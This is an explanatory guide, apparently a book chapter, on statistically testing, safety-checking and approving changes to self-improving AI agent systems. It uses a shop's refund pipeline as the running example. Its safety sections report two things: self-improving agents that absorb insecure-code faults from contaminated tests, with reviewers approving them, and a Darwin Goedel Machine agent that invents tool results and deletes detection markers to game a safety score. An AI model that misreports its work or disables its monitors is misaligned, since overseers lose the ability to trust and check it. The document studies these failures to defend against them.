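Eight wins and no losses give *p* = (½)⁸ ≈ 0.004, so luck alone would rarely produce this result. Five wins and three losses give *p* = 93/256 ≈ 0.36, which is weak evidence of an improvement. Greedy acceptance would keep both candidates, while a rule that requires *p* ≤ 0.05 would keep only the first.

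A candidate can't pass the test unless the versions disagree at least five times, because even four wins and no losses give *p* ≈ 0.06. The 24 wins and 20 losses give *p* ≈ 0.33, although they raise the score by the same two percentage points as four wins and no losses.

### Stopping early with PACE

For the paired test, the shop must decide in advance how many requests to use. If it instead checked the *p*-value after every request and stopped as soon as the value fell below 0.05, a change would have many chances to pass by luck, and the real error rate would exceed 5%. But stopping early is attractive because each request costs money.

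Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, offers a rule that lets the shop stop at any point. PACE stands for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation. It treats the evidence as a gambler's money, which starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by 1.5, each loss multiplies it by 0.5, and requests on which the versions agree leave it unchanged. PACE accepts the candidate when

*E* = 1.5^*w* × 0.5^*ℓ* ≥ 20

where *ℓ* is the number of losses. If the requests run out first, the incumbent stays.

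A candidate with no losses needs eight wins, because seven bring the evidence to only 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6. A candidate with one loss needs ten wins, because nine bring the evidence to only 19.2.

The threshold of 20 limits false acceptances to 5%. If a candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is no more likely than a loss, so the average multiplier is at most (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, and the expected evidence never rises above its starting value of 1. If more than one in 20 such candidates reached 20 and stopped there, they alone would push the average above 1, which is impossible. The 5% limit holds no matter when the test stops, so statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

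This freedom comes with stricter requirements. A candidate without losses needs eight wins, compared with five in a fixed-size test at the same 5% level. PACE can also miss real improvements, because one loss cancels about 1.7 wins. The evidence tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% of them is better than the incumbent, but PACE will usually reject it, even with many more requests. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would lower the break-even point to 55%, but a candidate without losses would then need 17 wins to pass.

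Shawn tested PACE in June 2026 on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems while another model edited their prompts. The acceptance rules used 40 problems, and Shawn checked their decisions on a separate set of 120. In one setting, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. In the other, there was no large improvement to find, and the models answered with some randomness, as they usually do when deployed.

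| Setting | Model size (parameters) | Changes greedy acceptance kept per run | Share that were false | Changes PACE kept per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction to remove | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 |
| | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 |
| No large improvement available | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 |
| | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 |
| | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

In the first setting, PACE kept only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. In the second, greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't measurably harm the largest model. "False" here includes changes that made no difference, so a high false rate doesn't always mean a worse system.

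A fixed-size paired test also kept only the real improvement in the first setting, and it kept fewer than one change per run in the second. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from requiring good evidence rather than from the betting rule. When Shawn made the harmful instruction milder, PACE gained 14 points of accuracy and greedy acceptance gained 18.

The evidence comes from one independent researcher, who tested only changes to prompts, on one family of small models, with three to five runs per setting. PACE should also work for changes to tools or links, because it uses only wins and losses. The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so it doesn't limit the errors in a whole run.

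### One error budget for many candidates

At a 5% error rate, 100 worthless candidates produce five false acceptances on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Even if a test is unlikely to accept any given bad change, a large share of the changes it accepts can be bad. Suppose only five of 100 candidates are real improvements. A test that finds all five and has a 5% false positive rate will also accept about five of the other 95, so about half the changes it keeps will not be improvements.

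Real runs test enough changes for false positives to matter. Srikanth and colleagues' AIDE² run accepted seven of 99 rewrites. If all 99 had been worthless, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would have accepted about five. The seven probably weren't all luck, given the final agent's results on benchmarks not used during the run.

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical guarantee, sets an error budget δ for the entire run. Each confirmation test spends part of it. One schedule that Wu and colleagues give allows the *k*-th test an error of

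α_*k* = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

These allowances never add up to more than δ, because 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. With δ = 5%, the chance of any false acceptance is at most 5%, however many candidates the system tests. The guarantee requires fresh evidence for each test, and every test uses up part of δ, even if the candidate fails. The system can keep more of δ for promising candidates by first screening them on a few development tasks.

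The requirements rise quickly. For the paired test of fixed size, a candidate with no losses needs this many wins:

| Confirmation test | Allowed error | Wins needed with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 6 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 7 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 12 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 18 |

If every AIDE² proposal had gone to a confirmation test under this schedule, the last accepted rewrite, at step 85, would have needed 18 wins with no losses, or more wins if it had lost any. Good changes proposed late therefore have to pass a much harder test than those proposed early.

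Wu and colleagues compared the shared budget with a flat 5% test of each candidate in simulations of 40 rounds, with 2,000 runs in each setting. When the best available changes were large, the shared budget accepted 5.0 useful changes per run, compared with 5.4 for the flat test. When they were small, it accepted 0.32 compared with 1.30, or about a quarter as many. The shared budget reduced the proportion of runs with a false acceptance from about 4% to 0.2% or less, but nearly all the errors it prevented were harmless, because the changes had no effect.

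Checking changes helped more in a numerical task where the proposer often suggested harmful settings. A rule that screened each candidate on only eight tasks accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The shared budget accepted no harmful changes and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but needed about nine times as many evaluations. The flat 5% test did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations, so this experiment supports confirming changes but gives no reason to prefer the shared budget.

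The revised paper treats its earlier training runs as exploratory because their evidence doesn't meet the paper's own standard. A new run, which trained an image classifier, tested only two changes. When the classifier with the first change disagreed with the incumbent, it was right 3,941 times and the incumbent was right 954 times, so the system adopted the change. The second change had gained 0.43 points on development images, but in the confirmation test the changed classifier was right in 401 disagreements and the incumbent in 405, so the system kept the incumbent. Greedy acceptance based on the development images would have adopted the second change.

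The successor that Sengupta built at the bank JPMorgan Chase keeps the idea of a shared budget but changes the schedule:

δ_*k* = δ / [*Z* *k* (ln(*k* + 1))²], with *Z* ≈ 3.39

Replacing *Z* with 2 would make the allowances add up to 1.69 times the budget. The gate calculates a lower limit for the candidate's gain that remains valid after repeated checks, then subtracts a margin in case the edit itself changes the tasks the agent will face. It accepts the edit if the result is above zero or below it by no more than a small tolerance. Otherwise it abstains and the incumbent stays. Each decision produces a certificate that records what the gate decided and how much of the budget it spent.

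Sengupta doesn't prove that this combination keeps its guarantee when a system writes its own edits. In the 52-bug run, the gate accepted no edits, so it made no false acceptances but also brought no improvement. Sengupta left it out of the full system because a round took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other scheduled components together.

### Reusing the same tasks safely

Testing every candidate on new requests takes a lot of work, because someone has to decide the right answer to each one. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system can reuse one evaluation set and still control errors over the whole run. Under its method, REUSE, the proposer sees only whether each candidate passed, not the scores or which tasks failed. The proposer may still study a separate development set freely.

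This restriction works because accept-or-reject answers reveal little. After nine rounds with one candidate each and two acceptances, there are only 36 possible histories, one for each way to place two acceptances among nine rounds. Given the history and everything else the proposer knows, the next candidate doesn't depend on the evaluation tasks. REUSE can therefore divide its error budget among all the histories that could have occurred. In round *t*, after *a* acceptances and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets

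δ(*t*, *a*) = α / [*t*(*t* + 1)(*a* + 1)(*a* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *a*) × *K*^(*a* + 1)]

where α is the budget for the run and C(*t* − 1, *a*) counts the ways to place the acceptances. With α = 5%, *K* = 1, *t* = 10 and *a* = 2, the allowance is about one in a million. REUSE spends part of that on estimating the total gain. If half is left for the acceptance test, a candidate needs 21 wins without a loss. When two versions of the refund system disagree on 20 of 200 requests, even a candidate that wins all 20 will fail.

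The shop would need far more requests to use this method. Sun and colleagues estimate the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect as

√(2*d* × ln(2/δ) / *n*)

where *d* is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree and *n* is the number of tasks. With 2,000 requests and a 10% disagreement rate, the candidate in round ten would need to be better by about four percentage points.

One test of REUSE used programs that classify types of forest, with evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. A model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. REUSE made no false acceptances, while up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were false acceptances. Its final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best competing method's, so its strictness did little harm in this test, but neither did the other methods' false acceptances.

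### SAGE and the cost of regressions

The tests described so far treat a fixed request and a broken one as equally important. A business may reasonably care more about regressions, because customers and staff already rely on what works. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, published in September, give regressions more weight and also limit how many a change may cause. SAGE accepts a candidate only if it meets three conditions:

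- *w* − λ*ℓ* is positive, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for one regression.
- The *p*-value is below a chosen level, such as 5%.
- The regressions make up no more than a fraction τ of the tasks that the incumbent solves.

The penalty also changes the *p*-value. To make up for its regressions, a candidate must win more than λ/(1 + λ) of the disagreements, so the test replaces the fair coin with one that lands on "win" that often:

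*p* = P(Binomial(*w* + *ℓ*, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ *w*)

The published formula has ">" instead of "≥", which must be an error. With ">", a candidate that won one task and lost none would get a *p*-value of zero and pass at any level, but the correct value at λ = 1 is 0.5. The *p*-value would also be zero when the versions never disagree, although the paper correctly gives it as 1. Anyone who implements SAGE should count outcomes with at least the observed number of wins, as Wu and colleagues do.

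With λ = 2, eight wins and no losses give *p* ≈ 0.04 and still pass at the 5% level. Ten wins and one loss give 0.08 and fail, although the ordinary paired test gives 0.006. The cap can also reject a candidate that passes the test. If the incumbent decides 150 requests correctly and τ is 2%, a candidate may break at most three of them, so the cap rejects one with 30 wins and four losses.

The experiments used five benchmarks and four models: DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6. The same optimiser edited a saved skill document under both rules, with equal numbers of proposals. SAGE lowered the regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations and matched greedy acceptance in the other. It also had the higher final score in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. The results for DeepSeek-V4 show where it helped most:

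| Benchmark | Regressions, greedy | Regressions, SAGE | Final score, greedy | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 36.5% | 0.0% | 34.15 | 48.78 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 16.6% | 0.0% | 47.56 | 51.22 |
| SearchQA (question answering) | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.71 | 84.15 |
| OfficeQA (office documents) | 42.8% | 0.0% | 32.93 | 45.12 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.58 | 72.92 |

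The scores are better evidence than the lack of regressions, because a gate that accepted no edits would also have no regressions. Comparing tasks individually, without the statistical test, accounted for 6.2 of the 8.7 points. The tables give no margins of error, and Wang and colleagues tuned λ, τ and the significance level on held-out data, so a new user may see smaller gains. SAGE handles only right-or-wrong scores, and its guarantee covers a single comparison, not the whole run. It also gives every regression the same weight, so paying a fraudulent $900 claim counts the same as wrongly refusing a $10 refund.

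A strict limit on regressions can also bring improvement to a halt. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse a rule that requires a minimum gain on failed tasks and limits how much results may change on solved ones. To be safe, the rule assumes that the candidate loses the full amount the limit allows. If the incumbent fails 10% of requests, the limit is 5% and measurement errors total six points, the rule can't confirm any improvement once accuracy passes

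1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.06 = 89.5%

The incumbent is already at 90%, so the system can't adopt a better candidate even if one exists. Measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the worst, raises the score at which improvement stops. A larger evaluation set also raises it by reducing measurement error.

### Do stricter rules produce better systems?

The strongest evidence against strict acceptance rules comes from Hu and Tang, who fixed their hypotheses before collecting the data. They compared greedy acceptance with two alternatives over complete runs. One adjusted its threshold using a pilot experiment, and the other chose a candidate on half the tasks and confirmed it on the rest. Neither produced better final systems than greedy acceptance. Shawn had found that accuracy declined when there was nothing to gain. Hu and Tang saw this decline in their exploratory runs, but not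 in the runs they had planned in advance.

Greedy acceptance may partly correct itself when a system reuses the same tasks to test each version. A version that wins by luck has an inflated score, which later candidates have to beat. This makes the rule stricter than it looks, but it can also lead the system to reject a better candidate. Hu and Tang's measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it.

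Their analysis also shows why no single threshold suits every system. Under a simplified model with independent errors, the best minimum for the measured gain is

threshold = −μ × *e*² / *s*²

Here μ is the average true effect of a proposal, *e* is the typical measurement error and *s* is how much the proposals' true effects vary. If the average proposal lowers accuracy by three points, and *e* and *s* are both five points, a candidate should show a measured gain of more than three points to be accepted. If the proposals are more alike, with *s* at 2.5 points, the threshold rises to 12 points. Greedy acceptance is right only when the average proposal makes no difference.

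SAGE's gains suggest the opposite, but SAGE used larger models, a different kind of edit and, unlike either of Hu and Tang's alternatives, a rule that penalises regressions. Strict rules clearly reduce the number of pointless changes, but the evidence that they improve the final system is mixed. Fewer pointless changes would help the shop even if accuracy didn't improve, because staff have to review each change before it goes into service.

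### Choosing the tasks and the rule

The size of the evaluation set should depend on the smallest gain worth detecting. Suppose two versions of the refund system disagree on 10% of requests and the candidate is truly better by five percentage points. A paired test at the 5% level has about a 62% chance of accepting the candidate with 200 requests and about a 95% chance with 400. The shop would need about 1,500 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain. Testing several candidates under a shared error budget would require more requests.

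Running each request several times reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but three runs of one request don't count as three independent requests. The shop should combine the three runs into one result before counting wins and losses.

Testing a change also requires separate sets of tasks. The proposer can study the transcripts from a development set, while a confirmation set stays hidden and returns only a pass or a fail. A third set, never used to decide whether to accept a change, measures the total gain. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about six points. An estimate with that much error can show that a claimed gain of 20 points is mostly luck, but it can't confirm a gain of three points.

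The shop has an advantage over researchers with a fixed benchmark because it receives new requests every day. If staff check 40 a week, they can build a new confirmation set of 200 requests in five weeks. A company with a large archive could instead draw a new random sample from it for each candidate, as Wu and colleagues did with their images, but the guarantee would cover only performance on the archive, not on future requests.

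Testing one candidate also provides little evidence about the process that produced it. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examines two methods in which agents learn by saving memories. Results varied widely between runs, and the agents got worse when they started from a strong baseline or received tasks in random order. A company should repeat the entire improvement process several times, with the tasks shuffled, before relying on such a method.

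The acceptance rule should abstain when the versions disagree too rarely, when the gain is smaller than the test can detect, or when the error budget is too small for the evidence available. Abstaining keeps the incumbent but doesn't show that the candidate is worse, so the shop can save the candidate and retest it on new requests if the new test has its own share of the error budget. Greedy acceptance is good enough for a low-stakes change such as a new closing line, but the shop should wait for more evidence before changing the deciding prompt, unless the incumbent is already making serious mistakes.

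## Testing whether a change is safe

When a candidate passes a strict acceptance rule, the shop knows only that it does better on the tasks in the evaluation set. If none of the shop's 200 requests asks for another customer's address, a candidate that would reveal one can still win every comparison. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues warn that changes chosen only for their benchmark score could introduce security flaws, and that the self-modification loop could make these flaws worse with each generation.

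### Self-improvement on contaminated tests

In September 2026 Roesner and Kohno examined what happens when someone tampers with the tests. They took the idea from a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. A compiler turns source code into working software, and Thompson described one that secretly adds a back door to other programs and to each new copy of itself. Anyone who read the source code would find nothing wrong. Roesner and Kohno asked whether a coding agent that writes its own next version could pass on a fault in a similar way. In their scenario the attacker controls the tests but not the agent's code or model.

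In one experiment, SICA, Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved themselves on contaminated programming tests that only insecure code could pass. The insecure code doesn't verify a website's identity, so an attacker on the network can impersonate the site. Each evolved agent then did ten ordinary tasks three times each. These tasks neither required insecure code nor hinted at it.

| Agent | Model | Insecure solutions after contaminated tests | After clean tests |
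|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | No run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | No run |

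Roesner and Kohno left SICA and Hyperagents as published, except for closing the answer leak in Hyperagents. The Darwin machine was harder to contaminate. Its original prompt calls for general improvements instead of fixes for one kind of task, and in early trials the machine never produced a tool that would carry the fault. Roesner and Kohno rewrote the prompt to encourage such tools, which the attacker in their scenario couldn't do. Even then, the fault reached ordinary tasks with only one of three models. With gpt-oss-120b, one run produced an unsafe tool, but the agent never used it.

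Every agent that wrote insecure code on all 30 attempts had a perfect score on the contaminated tests. A stricter statistical test wouldn't have helped, because the agents really had improved at those tests.

Reading the change might not have been enough either, because the new instruction sounded reasonable. In the SICA run with Sonnet 4.5, it told the agent to provide a way to skip the check "when needed". The agent skipped the check in all 30 solutions, although skipping was never needed. The same model wrote secure code inside the Darwin machine, so a company can't assume that a model will be equally safe in a different scaffold.

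The fault also appeared in tasks where fetching data was a minor step, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. Contaminated agents wrote insecure code in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, depending on the agent and the wording. The programs still did their main job, so they would have passed functional tests.

Other faults were harder to plant. Tests that pushed agents to skip a check on digital signatures led to insecure code in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the agent. An attempt to plant a hidden way to export records failed with SICA and Hyperagents but succeeded in one run of the altered Darwin machine, in 12 of 30 solutions.

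Each result comes from only one or two runs, and every task in the contaminated sets encouraged the fault. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few bad tasks among many good ones would have the same effect. They also know of no production software that these research agents have written.

An honest mistake could have a similar effect. Suppose the stand-in for staff approval in the shop's sandbox never responds. Every run that waits for approval then fails, so candidates that don't ask for it score higher. Before using a set of tests, the shop should check that the incumbent can pass them without breaking any rules.

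### What happens after the bad tests stop

Roesner and Kohno next took one contaminated agent of each kind and let it continue improving on other tests. The table shows the number of insecure solutions, out of 30, afterward.

| Tests used for further evolution | Darwin machine, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same contaminated tests | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean versions of those tests | 28 | 30 | 30 |
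| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests written to penalise this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tests gave the agents no reason to drop the unsafe tool or instruction, because code that skips the check passes them too. The security benchmark gave them no reason to either. Roesner and Kohno had added a task for this fault, but it didn't mention secure connections, so it often failed to trigger the unsafe behaviour. SICA's agent scored 100% on the benchmark but wrote insecure code in all 30 ordinary solutions.

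Only tests written with knowledge of the fault made a difference, and only Hyperagents removed the fault completely, by deleting the instruction. SICA kept a milder version of the instruction that skips the check only when a task calls for it. The Darwin machine built a second, safe tool but kept the unsafe one and sometimes used it. A company that suspects contamination but can't identify the fault would do better to return to a version from before those tests.

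### Reviewers that approved the fault

To guard against bad changes, SICA already uses three language-model reviewers, each with a different prompt, to assess every proposal. In the Qwen runs, all three supported making the insecure behaviour universal and objected only to the proposal's complexity and testing. In the Sonnet run, the agent that proposes changes called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the unsafe instruction remained.

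Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer told to veto any proposal that raised a security problem. In the first round, it approved the change, reasoning that the insecure code was meant for test environments and that an agent that kept the check would fail there. Half of the solutions to ordinary tasks were then insecure. In the next round, the reviewer objected that the proposal gave up security for a better score, and all the solutions that followed were secure.

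This was a single experiment with one model, but it suggests that a reviewer with a specific security task can help. It also suggests keeping the benchmark score out of the security review, since the argument for approving the fault relied on that score. Roesner and Kohno propose a veto that software enforces regardless of the score.

### Gaming a safety score

A system can also game a score meant to measure safety, as Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix on the Darwin Gödel Machine. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a long history to read, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, adds that the agent later read such invented results and concluded that its changes had passed.

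Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin machine to stop the model from imitating tool calls. The agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each candidate attempted three tasks. On each task, it earned one point for avoiding imitation and a second if it also used tools in every model call.

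Over 150 rounds, one agent averaged 1.67 points without gaming the score. One of the changes that led to it removed invented tool results from the model's text. Another agent reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two changes. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find even though the model could still invent tool results.

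Zhang and colleagues saw less gaming when they hid the detector from the agent, but the agent could still edit the evidence the detector relied on. A program outside the agent could record the tool calls instead, as the Infinity Machine's kernel does.

Sakana AI credits the discovery to the archive, which keeps a traceable record of every change. This agent had the best score in the run, but the list of edits showed that it had removed the markers. Sakana AI describes this case as easy to detect and says that preventing such attempts needs more work. It also calls the invented test results reward hacking, but that label fits less well because the benchmark's own tests determined the coding score, and inventing results wouldn't have raised it.

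### Checking invariants without running a model

Before a candidate runs, a short program can check the invariant that no refund above $100 reaches payment without staff approval. The program reads the candidate's list of nodes and links and does the following:

1. Remove the staff approval node and all its links.
2. Remove every link that a refund above $100 can't take, such as the one for refunds of $100 or less.
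3. Start at the first node, follow the remaining links and mark every node it reaches.
4. Reject the candidate if it has marked the payment node.

In the incumbent, the search stops at the deciding node because a large refund can only go forward through staff. If a candidate deletes the link to staff and sends every refund straight to payment, the search reaches the payment node and the program rejects the candidate. The search also catches a new link that sends lost parcels to payment regardless of the amount. It takes a fraction of a second, and its result holds whatever the models write, because it allows for a node using any link still open to it.

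The check depends on ordinary code comparing the amount with $100. If a model chooses the link instead, the program must treat both links as possible for a large refund, so it will reject the graph.

A reworded prompt can defeat the check without changing any links. Suppose a candidate's deciding prompt asks for the refund per item, and the payment node multiplies that figure by the number of items. For ten items at $90 each, the routing code reads $90 and doesn't send the refund to staff, but the payment node tries to refund $900. The payment service's limit would still catch this, because it applies to the full sum.

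| Change | Graph check | $100 limit in the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Sends every refund straight to payment | Catches it before release | Blocks refunds above $100 |
| Reports the refund per item | Misses it | Blocks refunds above $100 |
| Splits a $180 refund into two payments of $90 | Misses it | Misses it, unless the service adds up the payments for each order |
| Pays doubtful claims of $95 | Misses it | Misses it |

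Only a trial run can find the doubtful claims.

### Why no checker works for all code

The graph check always finishes because the graph has a finite number of nodes and the search needs to visit each only once, but no equivalent check is guaranteed to finish on arbitrary code.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever pay more than $100 without approval. If one existed, we could take any program Q that makes no payments and write a new program that runs Q and then pays $900 without approval. The new program breaks the rule exactly when Q finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such Q ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs or no programs have. The Darwin machine edits Python, which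 can express any computation, so the limit applies to its candidates.

These theorems rule out only a checker that always answers, is always right and works on every program. A practical checker can answer "unsure", or reject some safe programs to catch all the unsafe ones. A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state, but even one kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is far too many.

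The shop can avoid much of the problem by limiting what a candidate can include. The short search is enough to check the path to payment if the graph controls all routing and only the payment service holds the bank credentials. But a node that can run any code and reach the bank itself can pay without using the payment node, so the search can't show that payments are safe. These limits also prevent the system from inventing designs that need such freedom.

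### A safety test suite

The shop needs a set of safety tests for behaviour that depends on the meaning of text, and it should run them on every serious candidate. Some should be fixed requests that the system must refuse or send to staff. For example, a customer might ask for somebody else's address, ask for a refund to a different person's card, or claim to be a manager who has already approved $900. The shop should use the logs of the stand-in services to score what the candidate did, because a candidate can refuse a refund in its reply and still send the money.

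The shop should compare each candidate with both the current version and a version that people have examined closely. If each new version is allowed to refuse two percentage points fewer harmful requests than the one before, the refusal rate can fall 40 points over 20 versions without any of them failing the test.

Safety tests also need a different burden of proof. An inconclusive test of improvement leaves the current version in place, but an inconclusive safety test lets the new version through if the shop asks only whether safety has fallen significantly. Small tests are often inconclusive. With 100 independent requests for each version and refusal rates near 95%, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so the test can't rule out a drop of five. The shop should instead require evidence that any drop is smaller than a limit set in advance.

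The suite also needs held-out tasks that differ from the evaluation set. Roesner and Kohno found the insecure code by giving agents ordinary work, and obvious security tests could have missed some of it. The agents that had learned to skip signature checks solved every task safely when the tasks had names such as "authenticate_user". On neutral tasks, one of those agents wrote insecure code in 43 of 48 solutions. The shop should include routine requests where the risky action is incidental, such as a delivery question that also mentions a refund. Staff who haven't seen the evaluation set could write them.

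If the candidate changes or writes code, the shop can run a security scanner, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns. Roesner and Kohno expect scanners to detect the fault in their contaminated agents easily, but they also expect attackers to turn to subtler faults. In SICA and Hyperagents, the fault was an instruction to the model, and a scanner built for code may miss a fault written in English. Scanning the code that the candidate writes during its trials would cover that case better.

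Roesner and Kohno also suggest adding trusted internal tests to any external benchmark, so that a system loses points during the search if it becomes less secure. Because the proposer may then fit its changes to those tests, the final safety check needs its own hidden tests, just as the test of improvement does.

### Checking only what a change affects

Reviewing every change in full becomes harder as a system grows. *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) tests a method called GRACE, which checks only the part of a prompt near an edit. GRACE represents a single system prompt as a graph whose nodes are pieces of instruction rather than model calls. The graph for a telecom support agent's prompt has 335 pieces joined by 442 links. Each link records that one piece supports another, refines it or comes before it in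 a procedure.

When an update touches a set of pieces *U*, GRACE collects every piece within *k* links of any of them:

*N*ₖ(*U*) = {*v* : distance from *v* to the nearest member of *U* ≤ *k*}

GRACE starts with *k* = 3. A language model looks for contradictions and redundant instructions within that neighbourhood and repairs what it finds. If it found any problems, GRACE checks again with *k* = 6 and then, if necessary, *k* = 9.

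Hsu and Lu updated an agent's prompt ten times, using lessons from failed conversations, and repeated the whole process five times. They measured the share of 66 held-out tasks that the agent solved on all three attempts. It solved 9.1% with the original prompt, 66.1% with the GRACE version, and 19.1% with a method that edited the prompt as plain text. GRACE without its neighbourhood check reached 45.8% after six updates but fell to 24.8% after ten, which suggests that the check matters more as edits accumulate.

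The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GRACE made about six model calls per update while the plain-text method made one. Hsu and Lu didn't test a plain-text method with the same number of calls, and they used only one kind of work and one agent model. They also measured reliability, not safety. A harmful instruction that is consistent with all its neighbours is neither a contradiction nor redundant, so it doesn't meet GRACE's criteria for removal. The update also goes ahead if problems remain after the third round, whereas a safety check would have to stop it.

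The same idea could help with a prompt graph. If a candidate deletes the link from the decision to staff approval, a scoped review would include the deciding prompt, so the reviewer could spot its outdated statement that staff will check large amounts. This would save the shop little reviewing work, because the refund system has only six nodes, all within three links of the decision. It could save a company with hundreds of nodes much more.

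Parts that connect to everything need to be handled separately. GRACE ignores links through the statement of the agent's identity, because every rule connects to it and the whole prompt would otherwise be within two links of any edit. In the refund system, the memory file and the choice of model connect just as widely, but the shop can't safely ignore those connections, so a change to either should go through the full safety suite. The search for unapproved paths to payment should also cover the whole graph every time, because it takes very little computation and a new path can start far from the payment node.

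## Approving or rejecting a change

A candidate that passes its improvement and safety tests still needs approval, because tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. An approver can consider others, such as a strike at the carrier. Tests can also miss rare faults, and someone with authority over the shop's money has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If the change does harm, that person has to explain the decision and put things right.

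The approver can approve the candidate, reject it or ask for more evidence. If nobody answers, the incumbent should stay in use, so that a backlog of reviews never leads to the release of an unapproved change.

### The approval record

Suppose a candidate adds a node that fetches the carrier's delivery record before the deciding node handles a late parcel. With invented figures, the approver's record might look like this:

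| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Candidate 42, to replace incumbent 41 |
| Exact difference | One new node and two new links, for late parcels only. One new sentence in the deciding prompt: "If the customer and the carrier's record disagree, follow the record." |
| Stated reason | In the development set, most wrong decisions about late parcels relied on the customer's guess at the delivery date |
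| Test results | 161 of 200 requests right, against 150. 14 wins, 3 regressions, *p* ≈ 0.006. Gain of 5.5 percentage points, 95% interval 1.5 to 9.5 |
| Safety results | No failures on 100 safety requests, so the true failure rate is probably below 3% |
| Regressions | Requests 31, 88 and 140: refused a refund for a parcel that the carrier had recorded as delivered but that arrived days later |
| New permissions | Reads the carrier's tracking service, whose text enters the deciding prompt. Payment limits unchanged |
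| Way back | Restore version 41 and reopen the refusals that relied on the carrier's record, which the log lists |
| Earlier attempts | Candidate 38, which fetched the record for every request. Rejected |
| Decision | Rejected by the head of refunds, who signs and dates the record |

The gain is probably real, and a rule based only on the *p*-value would accept the candidate. But the head of refunds has a reason to reject it, because in all three regressions the carrier had recorded a delivery that hadn't happened yet. The head of refunds knows that the carrier owes the shop compensation for late parcels, so the carrier gains by recording them as delivered. The old requests date from a time when those records didn't decide refunds, so they can't show how the carrier would respond if they did.

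The proposer can try again without the sentence that ranks the carrier's record above the customer's account, but the new version needs its own tests. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an approver will pass a harmful change. If an approver wrongly passes a harmful change 10% of the time and judges each attempt independently, the chance of approving at least one of ten slightly different harmful versions is about 65%. The record lists earlier attempts for this reason.

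The scaffold should fill in every part of the record except the stated reason and the decision, because a proposer that wrote it all could leave out a regression. The approval should cover only the exact files the approver saw, which a fingerprint like the one in Ouroboros can enforce.

### Choosing the approver

Who should approve a change depends on how much a bad change could cost, how many customers it would reach, and whether the shop could undo it. The matches below between changes and approvers are based on these factors, not on experimental results.

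| Approver | Main strength | Main weakness | Suitable change to the refund system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Fast and consistent | Considers only what the tests measure | A new closing line |
| Second model | Reads every line of every change | May share the proposer's blind spots | A clearer layout for the reply |
| One person | Knows the business and can answer for the decision | Gets tired, and may want the change to succeed | The new rule about photographs |
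| Two people | One may notice what the other misses | Each may rely on the other | A new tool that brings in outside text |
| Committee | Combines legal, financial and technical knowledge | Slow, and no member may feel responsible | The owner's decision to raise the $100 limit |

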